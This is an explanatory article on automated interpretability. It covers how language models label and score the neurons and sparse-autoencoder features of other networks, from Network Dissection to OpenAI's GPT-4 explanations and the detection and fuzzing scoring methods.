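# Automated interpretability: using language models to explain the parts of neural networks

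## What is being explained, and how the work came to be automated

Automated interpretability means using one AI model to describe what a part of another neural network does, in words or some other readable form, and to test whether the description is accurate. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to understand networks by breaking them into parts and working out what each part contributes. At first they inspected the parts by eye, one at a time. From 2017 onwards they used software for more of this work, and since 2023 large language models have done much of the describing.

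Part of the motive is safety. OpenAI, which built the system that brought language models into this work, points out that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, and that examining its internals might. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) mention a more ambitious aim called enumerative safety, which means producing a readable list of everything a model computes with, complete enough to guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously. They call this a dream, but it helps explain why researchers want to describe every part, not just a sample.

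### Neurons and their activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers. In GPT models, these layers are grouped into blocks of two, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then computes on the result. After the last block, the model converts the numbers into a probability for each possible next token.

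The neurons are the units inside the MLP layers. At every token, each neuron outputs a single number, its activation, and the neuron is active when that number is above zero or above a threshold set by the researcher. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. The hard part is finding out what the activations mean. The obvious approach is to gather the passages on which a neuron is most active and look for what they have in common.

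Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. How common polysemantic neurons are depends on the network and on who is judging. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons of an image classifier by hand and judged 31 percent to be polysemantic.

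The leading hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works if few of the concepts occur at the same time. Bricken and colleagues add a second cause that doesn't require superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron responds to A alone, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in context A, but must split its probability equally among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore pushes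 towards the neuron that responds to two contexts. Because a polysemantic neuron has several meanings, even the best short description of it will leave something out.

### From neurons to dictionary features

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, the sensible thing is to look for the combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. It rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by two steps:

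$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of $n$ numbers that make up the state at one token. The encoder turns it into $M$ feature activations, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original state. Training minimises

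$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0,$$

which is the squared error of the approximation plus a charge of $\lambda$ for every active feature. (Earlier SAEs charged for the total size of the activations instead of their number.) In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied, fewer than 60 features are active at a time, out of as many as 131,000.

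The objective contains no term for meaning, so whether the features make sense to people has to be tested. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of their training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron in the model does the same, and the one whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. To see how typical this was, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a rubric where a score above 8 meant, in the team's subjective view, quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features, which he rated separately at different strengths of activation, and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about what they responded to.

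That is strong evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons, at least in a one-layer model, but weaker evidence that they are the network's real building blocks. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, so the number of features reflects the researcher's choice and does not measure how many concepts the model uses. When they replaced the MLP layer's activations with the output of their main 4,096-feature dictionary, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit that the layer provides, and labelling those features cannot explain the rest. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call dictionary entries "latents", to avoid suggesting that they are the model's own concepts, and describe SAEs as an immature technique. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in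 NLP* and found that differences in design, goals and experimental settings complicate conclusions about how effective SAEs are.

### Why people cannot label the parts by hand

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, is small by current standards, but it has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total. If a person spent five minutes explaining each neuron, the work would take about 25,600 hours, or nearly 13 years full-time. The five minutes is an assumption, and is probably too short for polysemantic neurons.

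Dictionaries make the neurons easier to understand but greatly increase the number of things to explain. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features at three places in every layer. Just one place per layer gives 5.5 million features, which would take some 230 years to explain at the same pace. The main Gemma Scope release contains over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

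Hand-labelling has stayed tiny by comparison. The blind rating in *Towards Monosemanticity* covered only 162 features and neurons, which the researchers attribute to the labour involved. A sample of that size is enough to estimate how interpretable a dictionary is on average, but it is little use for finding the one feature behind a particular behaviour, since that feature will almost certainly lie outside the sample. Paulo and colleagues estimate that having a language model write the descriptions costs $200 per million features.

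### Three roles and the order of work

The subject model is the network whose parts researchers want to explain. These parts, called components here, may be neurons, features, attention heads or groups of these. A second model, the explainer, writes a short description of a component, called a label. A third, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the component will be active, without seeing its actual activations. Researchers then compare the predictions with the actual activations.

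The same model can fill two of the roles. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer to explain GPT-2 XL. They called the scorer a simulator, as do Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, their clear class notes on this work. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write one-sentence labels and test the other's. This makes it harder for a label to score well merely because the model that wrote it and the model testing it phrase things the same way.

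The work usually runs in this order:

1. Collect activations. Researchers run the subject model over a large body of text and record where each component is active. Their choice of text limits everything afterwards. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, an average of 15 percent of the features in each layer's 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary were never active, and a feature without examples cannot get a label from examples.
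2. Write a label. The explainer receives some activating examples, which are stretches of text on which the component is active, usually with the active tokens marked. One feature in the same study was active on "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and the explainer described it as marking prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with the sense of a return or reversal.
3. Score the label. The scorer receives the label and fresh passages. For the feature just described, a useful label should let it pick out "We needed to go back to" and reject a passage about frozen pizzas.
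4. Check and revise. OpenAI had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own labels, looked at the neuron's activations on them and had GPT-4 rewrite the label accordingly, which raised the scores. Researchers also need to check the scoring itself, for example against human judgement or on components whose function they already know.

A one-shot pipeline is a fixed procedure in which the explainer sees prepared evidence once and then answers. Most systems up to 2023 work this way.

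### From a fixed list of concepts to trained explainers

The earliest automatic method dealt with images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked down to the pixel. They ran an image classifier over the collection and kept, for each unit, the 0.5 percent of image locations with the highest activations. Then they compared this region $M$ with the region $L$ that a concept occupies, by intersection over union:

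$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A unit that scored above 0.04, a low threshold, counted as a detector and was named after its best-matching concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

Human raters checked the labels for units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because the Broden data set had too few words for the simple patterns that those units respond to. A unit that detects something absent from the data set scores badly.

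Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They mixed the 256 units of that last convolutional layer by a random rotation, which leaves the information in the layer intact, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. Individual units therefore match concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do, but later results with dictionary features suggest that they are not the best directions available, at least in language models.

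Network Dissection labelled units automatically, but it gave each unit only one concept from a fixed vocabulary. In 2020 Mu and Andreas allowed labels that joined several concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and a unit previously labelled "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general.

MILAN removed the fixed vocabulary. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, took about 20,000 units from seven vision models, showed people the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each unit, which gave 60,000 descriptions. With these the researchers trained a captioning model to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for the set of image regions $E$, and a language model to estimate $p(d)$, the probability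 of that description for any unit whatever. MILAN generates 50 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. The subtraction penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. On networks held out from training, the descriptions agreed with human ones better than those of Network Dissection did (0.38 against 0.24 for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are). The failures are instructive too. MILAN called brass instruments noodle dishes, fell back on vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region.

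Collecting sixty thousand human descriptions takes a lot of work, and a model trained on them may do worse on unfamiliar material. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no such descriptions. It uses CLIP, an existing model that places images and texts in a common space, so that a picture lies close to words that fit it. The method computes how well each word in a list, typically 20,000 common English words, fits each of a large set of unlabelled images. It also records how active the neuron is on the same images, then labels the neuron with the word whose fit across the images best matches that activity. This labels every neuron in five layers of the classifier ResNet-50 in four minutes.

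Oikarinen and Weng also tested CLIP-Dissect on neurons whose correct labels are known. Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for one class, so its correct label is the name of that class. On ResNet-50, the similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the class names was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for MILAN and 0.30 for Network Dissection. These neurons are presumably the easiest in the network to label, since training forces each of them to stand for a single thing. The researchers also judged 500 randomly chosen neurons themselves and found the label a good match for 65.5 percent on average.

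In May 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to language models, using GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in place of the special-purpose machinery. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons and scored the labels by predicting activations from them. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the vast majority scored poorly. Anyone with access to a strong language model could now label a whole network and get a score for every label.

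Later that year researchers turned from explaining neurons to explaining dictionary features. Cunningham and colleagues reported in September that SAE features scored better under automatic labelling than the output of comparable methods. In October Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, label features and predict their activations from the labels. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. During 2024 Anthropic applied a similar procedure to features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and the open-source pipeline of Paulo and colleagues then made it affordable for groups outside the large companies to label millions of features.

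Starting in 2023, another line of work gave tools to the explainer and let it choose its own evidence. MAIA, an agent for interpreting vision models, can generate and edit images to test a hypothesis about a neuron. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) interprets SAE features by both what activates them and how they affect the model's output. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) presents a tool-using agent that needs no training.

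Since 2024, researchers have also trained models specifically to write explanations, instead of prompting a general model. Some of these explainers work from the subject model's internal numbers rather than from selected text. Activation Oracles, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) dates to 2025, are language models trained as general-purpose explainers of activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates explanations for SAE features by putting their internal representations into words.

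## Writing a label from the text that activates a component

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues point out in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that most evaluations of SAE features still rely on the one-shot pipeline, despite the newer agents and trained explainers. Paulo and colleagues' version is the most useful to follow because they varied its settings one at a time. By default, they record activations over 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus. For each feature, they show Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each and ask for a label.

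To compare settings, they used a test set of more than 500 features and scored each label on 200 passages, half of which activated the feature. The two scores that matter most here are detection, in which a scorer predicts which passages activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which it checks whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. A label taken at random from another feature scores about 0.51 on both.

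### Collecting the activations

Some features are never active on the sample, and others are active so rarely that the explainer has little to work with. Paulo and colleagues cut their text into stretches of 256 tokens, although the developers of the SAEs had trained them on stretches of 1,024. For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B, they report these average shares of features per layer:

| Dictionary | Corpus | Stretch length | Never active | Active fewer than about 200 times |
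|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 5% | not given |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | not given | about 10% |

The Pile, another public corpus, resembles the SAEs' training data more closely, and switching to it recovered more features than restoring the full context length did. The smaller dictionary has fewer rarely active features, which suggests to Paulo and colleagues that the larger one learned more features specific to its training data.

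For features that were active often enough to label, the choice of corpus had little effect on average label quality. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile. The corpus has a much larger effect on which features get a label.

Small samples lose far more features. Van der Ben and colleagues took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of their corpora. That is 320,000 tokens per corpus, about a thirtieth of the usual 10 million. Requiring ten activating examples per feature then excluded 51 percent of the features they could otherwise have studied in Apertus-8B, an open language model.

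Scanning a large corpus takes a lot of compute, so the agent in *From Input to Output* instead runs short sequences through the subject model whenever it needs evidence. This should work best for features that respond to a particular token whatever surrounds it. The research group EleutherAI, which published a forerunner of the running case in July 2024, tested how common such features are in GPT-2. It selected features with at most twenty distinct tokens among the top 80 percent of their activations, put each of those tokens into a string of 19 random ones, and checked whether the feature was still active. A substantial share of features in the early layers passed, and a simple rule could label these without an explainer.

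Researchers choose the length of the examples separately from the length of the stretches. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the example length slightly did not significantly change the scores, but they expect 32 tokens to be too few for features that depend on longer passages, and they left those features to future work. Researchers also place the window differently. The examples in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* contain the target token and up to 32 tokens before it, while those in *SAEVerbalizer* extend up to 18 tokens on either side of the most active token. In a GPT-type model, later text cannot influence the activation, but it may reveal what the feature helps to predict.

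### Choosing which examples to show

OpenAI's original method took the five excerpts, out of 60,000, that activated a component most strongly. These are usually the clearest examples of what the component responds to, but they come only from the top of its activation range. A researcher can instead draw at random from all activating examples, or take the same number from each tenth (decile) of the activation range.

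Paulo and colleagues compared the three ways of choosing examples. Labels written from the strongest examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73 and a median detection score of 0.72. Random sampling raised these to 0.76 and 0.74, and sampling by strength gave 0.77 and 0.74. These gains are small compared with the differences between features. With sampling by strength, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.87.

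For individual features, the choice can matter a great deal, and in either direction. These are two features of the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionaries, with their labels shortened:

| Feature | Label from the strongest examples | Fuzzing / detection | Label from the whole range | Fuzzing / detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, no. 209 | The concept of a buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 / 0.74 | Words for separation in space or time, or colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 / 0.93 |
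| Layer 32, no. 293 | Descriptions of food, or of events involving food | 0.89 / 0.89 | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 / 0.54 |

The first feature apparently responds to a string of letters as well as to a concept, and an explainer that saw only the strongest examples missed this. For the second feature, the weaker examples varied so much that the explainer missed the connection to food and wrote a label barely better than a random one.

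On average, a label written from the strongest examples is more specific. It helps the scorer reject passages that don't activate the feature, but the scorer then misses many passages that activate it weakly. Accuracy falls as activations weaken for every kind of label, but fastest for this kind.

The advantage of sampling the whole range depends partly on how the labels are tested. Paulo and colleagues took equal numbers of activating test passages from each decile, which favours labels written from the same mixture. EleutherAI got similar results in 2024 and gave the same reason for them. On a third score, which uses a text-matching model to measure how similar the label and the passage are, labels written from the strongest examples scored highest (0.70, against 0.66 for random sampling and 0.68 for sampling by strength).

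Whether a label should explain weak activations depends on what it will be used for. EleutherAI's researchers observe that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature's main concept, particularly in small dictionaries. Someone who wants to know what it means when a feature is strongly active may reasonably prefer the narrower label, but predicting whenever the feature is active requires the broader one.

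Several teams compromise by mixing the strongest examples with weaker ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) groups its examples by strength in the prompt, so that the explainer can see how the text changes as the activation rises.

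The number of examples matters less. In the running case, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with ten examples to 0.72 with twenty and 0.74 with forty, then fell to 0.73 with sixty. Dugan and colleagues use only ten.

Chance also plays a part, and a large one in the tests of van der Ben and colleagues. They repeated the evaluation with different random draws of activating examples and measured how far each feature kept its score, using the intraclass correlation:

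$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance from lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score from one draw to the next. The ICC is near 1 when features keep their scores across draws and near 0 when the scores depend mostly on the draw. For detection, it was 0.18 on the small model Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. The labels stayed similar by two automatic measures, so either most of the instability arose in scoring or the measures missed differences that matter. The small text samples probably added to the instability, so a pipeline that draws on 10 million tokens may produce more stable scores.

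### Marking the activations in the prompt

The explainer also needs to know which tokens in each example activated the component. Bills and colleagues wrote every token on its own line, followed by its activation. Lee and colleagues objected that this takes four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard for a person to read. In 2023 they tried four alternatives on neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers. They measured the simulation score, the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a scorer predicts from the label. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

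| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of tokens and activations | 2,338 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 3.49 / 4.37 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 4.31 / 4.40 |
| Brackets around the most active tokens | 886 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 4.05 / 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 4.20 / 4.35 |
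| Brackets and list, with activation values | 1,360 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 3.84 / 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, every alternative prompt beat the original, and including the activation values seemed to do more harm than good. With GPT-4, the differences were no longer statistically significant, but the best prompt still needed less than half as many tokens as the original.

Later pipelines mostly mark the tokens inside running text, though in later tests the format made little difference when the explainer was capable. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the active tokens and list their activations after each example. Leaving out the activations lowered the median fuzzing and detection scores by 0.01 each. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *FADE* that pairs of words and activations did slightly better than marked text, contrary to earlier work.

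Some features are active on a large share of the tokens in a passage, and marking every active token would hide the pattern. Dugan and colleagues therefore mark only tokens where the activation exceeds 10 percent of the feature's highest activation anywhere. *SAEVerbalizer* sets the threshold at 60 percent of the highest activation in the same snippet and marks the peak separately. With a threshold set per snippet, a weak example can look just like a strong one unless the prompt also gives the activation values.

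In the rest of the prompt, Paulo and colleagues give the explainer instructions and worked examples. They tell it to be concise, to summarise patterns instead of listing tokens, and not to offer several alternative interpretations. One example marks "over the moon" and "than meets the eye", and its sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with a positive sentiment.

A real feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B shows what comes out at the other end. Bold type stands for the brackets:

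- **Activating examples:** "This **is needed** because Magento ..." and "For instance, this **is** technically correct syntax".
- **Label:** verbs that link a subject to additional information, often with a formal or descriptive tone.
- **Scores:** 0.90 for fuzzing and 0.43 for detection.

The label is accurate about the tokens, so the scorer does well when the tokens are marked. But nearly any English passage contains a linking verb, and the label is too vague about the context for the scorer to tell which passages activate the feature.

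Passages that do not activate the feature could help with this. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on numerical representations of scientific abstracts. They gave GPT-4o the five abstracts that most strongly activated a feature, along with random abstracts that did not activate it, and asked for topics that appeared only in the first group. Dugan and colleagues also include documents that do not activate the feature.

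Random passages are probably not the best examples of inactive text to show an explainer. Most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of the text, so a random passage is usually unrelated to the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". To learn that condition, an explainer would need to see passages that contain "stop" but where the feature is inactive.

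### Choosing the explainer, and what it costs

A better explainer improves the labels only up to a point. In the running case, moving from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B model raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger commercial model, reached only 0.75, though Paulo and colleagues note that they had not adapted their prompts to it. Labels that a person wrote for 100 of the features scored 0.74. These last three scores are so close that the limit probably comes from the examples, the features or the scorer. The human labels did have a higher median simulation score (0.36, against about 0.30 for the two larger models), so a person may still be better at saying exactly which tokens are active.

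Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, did not help either. The prompt told the explainer to list some marked tokens, note what the examples had in common, and then state a hypothesis. The fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73, while labels took much longer to generate, so Paulo and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. EleutherAI had already found that it made Llama 3 70B focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Both tests used Llama models from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length.

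The 2026 evidence on whether the choice of explainer matters is mixed. Van der Ben and colleagues replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini and found similar average detection scores. Scores for individual features were also largely stable, with an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia-160M and 0.85 on Apertus-8B, far higher than when they changed the draw of examples. For simulation scores, the ICC was only 0.57 and 0.44. Both explainers are small, cheap models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger one would do better. Dugan and colleagues also used a light model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

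Price is a good reason to use a cheaper model for labelling. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of labelling a million features at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on about 960 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label.

The estimate of $200 per million features in the running case looks somewhat low. Forty examples of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per feature, not counting instructions, or 1.28 billion tokens for a million features. That would cost around $440 at about 34 cents per million tokens, the price implied by the same researchers' figures for scoring with Llama 70B. Writing the labels is still much cheaper than running a fuzzing test on 100 passages per feature, which by their figures costs about $6,800 per million features.

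At these prices, researchers can afford to label every feature several times with different explainers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *DECODE* because they found that explainers often contradict one another about the same feature, which average scores would not reveal. Their system runs three explainers on each of 16,384 features and treats agreement as a sign that a label is reliable. Since the three may agree because they share a bias, the system also compares three different scores for each label and has people inspect selected features.

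## Scoring a label by predicting where the component is active

If a label is right, a scorer given only the label should predict when the component will be active. William Saunders devised the original test at OpenAI, according to the credits of the paper by Bills and colleagues. Most later scores use versions of this test that need less compute, and each version misses different kinds of errors.

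### Simulation scoring

In the original procedure the scorer predicts an activation for every token:

1. Researchers pick passages that the explainer has not seen and record the component's real activation at each token.
2. They give the scorer the label, a passage and a few solved examples from other components. Activations in the examples run from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest.
3. For each token, the scorer gives a probability to each of the eleven possible values, and the prediction is their weighted average. A scorer that puts 70 percent on 0, 20 percent on 5 and 10 percent on 10 predicts 2.
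4. The researchers compute the correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens of all passages.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes the simulation score as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where $a_{st}$ is the real activation at token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted one, and the bars stand for averages over all tokens. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and it is around 0 when they have no linear relation.

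The predictions don't have to match the real activations in size. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves the correlation unchanged because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread. The relative differences between predictions do affect the score, so a scorer that ranks the tokens correctly but exaggerates the differences among those with weak activations gets a lower score.

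*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives scores for the first five features of one dictionary, which show what typical values look like:

| Label written by GPT-4 (shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
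| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The scorer's predictions from the last label were slightly worse than chance, because the feature tended to be less active where the scorer expected more activity. The label is also so vague that a scorer could apply it to almost any sentence.

Researchers can get the predictions in two ways. In all-at-once prediction, the prompt lists every token of the passage with the word "unknown" in place of its activation. The researchers then read off the probability that the scorer gave to each number at each of those positions, so one run covers the whole passage. This requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text in its own prompt, and Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of the leading closed models do not supply them. In token-by-token prediction, the scorer gets a separate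 prompt for each token and writes out a number. This works with any model but takes several times as much compute.

Simulation scores can also guide a search for components that are easier to explain. Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI's team started with random combinations of neurons and wrote a label for each. The scorer used the label to predict the combination's activations, and the team then adjusted the combination to raise its correlation with those predictions. They repeated these steps until the scores were high. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting combinations scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for single neurons.

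### Why rare activity makes scoring hard

The score depends heavily on the passages used for the test. Random passages show how the component normally behaves, but most components are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no activity.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider a feature that is active on one token in 10,000. Five random 64-token passages contain 320 tokens, and the chance that the feature is active on at least one of them is about 3 percent. In the other 97 percent of cases, every real activation is zero, so the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero. To see 50 active tokens, a researcher would need about 500,000 tokens of random text. At Paulo and colleagues' price for all-at-once prediction with Llama 3.1 70B, predicting activations on that much text would cost about $5.60 per feature, or $5.6 million for a million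 features.

OpenAI therefore also used top-and-random sets, which guarantee some activity by combining five of the passages where the component is most active with five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht add that even if no short label fits a polysemantic neuron, testing whether the method can explain the neuron's strongest activity suggests how well it would work on components with a single meaning.

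The drawback is that the score applies to an artificial mixture of text. OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Such a label may explain much less of what the neuron does in ordinary text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained, treating each label as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. The precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations were wrong.

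When the test set combines top-activating passages with random ones, the scorer can also get part of its score by distinguishing the two groups, even if it can't identify which tokens in the top-activating passages are active.

Outliers can also squeeze all the other values together, because the scale from 0 to 10 depends on the component's highest activation. If a feature usually has activations between 1 and 5 but once reaches 50, everything in its usual range becomes 0 or 1. Zhang and Wang object that important differences in strength then go untested.

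### Detection

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly indicate whether a feature is active, not how strongly. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activations is between zero and its typical active value. They therefore score labels using yes-or-no questions about whether the feature is active, instead of predicted activation values.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and several whole passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature (five from each tenth of the activation range) and 20 random passages that did not. The scorer received five passages at a time, in random order, and returned a list of ones and zeros.

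Because the two groups may differ in size, researchers usually report balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{non-activating passages rejected}}{\text{all non-activating passages}}\right)$$

A scorer that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 0.5. Without this correction and a deliberate choice of activating passages, a rare feature would make any label look good. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, with a label that mentions only Socrates. A random sample would probably contain neither, so the scorer would reject every passage and be right every time. A feature that is active nearly everywhere causes the opposite problem, because there are no inactive passages to reveal false alarms.

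Balanced accuracy is a fair way to compare labels, but a poor guide to how well a label would work for finding a feature's activity in a large body of text. Suppose that a scorer using a label accepts 90 percent of activating passages and rejects 90 percent of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9. If only one passage in 1,000 activates the feature in ordinary text, then out of 100,000 passages the scorer correctly accepts 90 and wrongly accepts 9,990. Less than 1 percent of the passages it accepts activate the feature.

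Detection also doesn't test where in the passage the feature is active, so a label that describes the topic correctly can score well even if it is wrong about which tokens activate the feature.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing restores some of this information by marking tokens in each passage. The scorer is supposed to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the label.

Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is yes for a passage with "tight end" marked, and no for one with "about" and "men" marked, even though that passage is about football coaches. In the detection version of the example, the sample answer is yes for a passage with "tackle" and "guard" but no for one with "defensive end". All three are football positions, so a careful person might answer differently.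 Some disagreement between scorers probably comes from loosely worded labels like this one.

To make the wrongly marked passages, EleutherAI took passages that activated the feature and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in them, matching the average number marked in the correct passages. Fuzzing therefore mostly tests whether the scorer can tell an active token from an unrelated one. It can fail to catch a label that describes the right words but not the context in which they matter. The label about linking verbs had this fault, and it scored far better on fuzzing than on detection.

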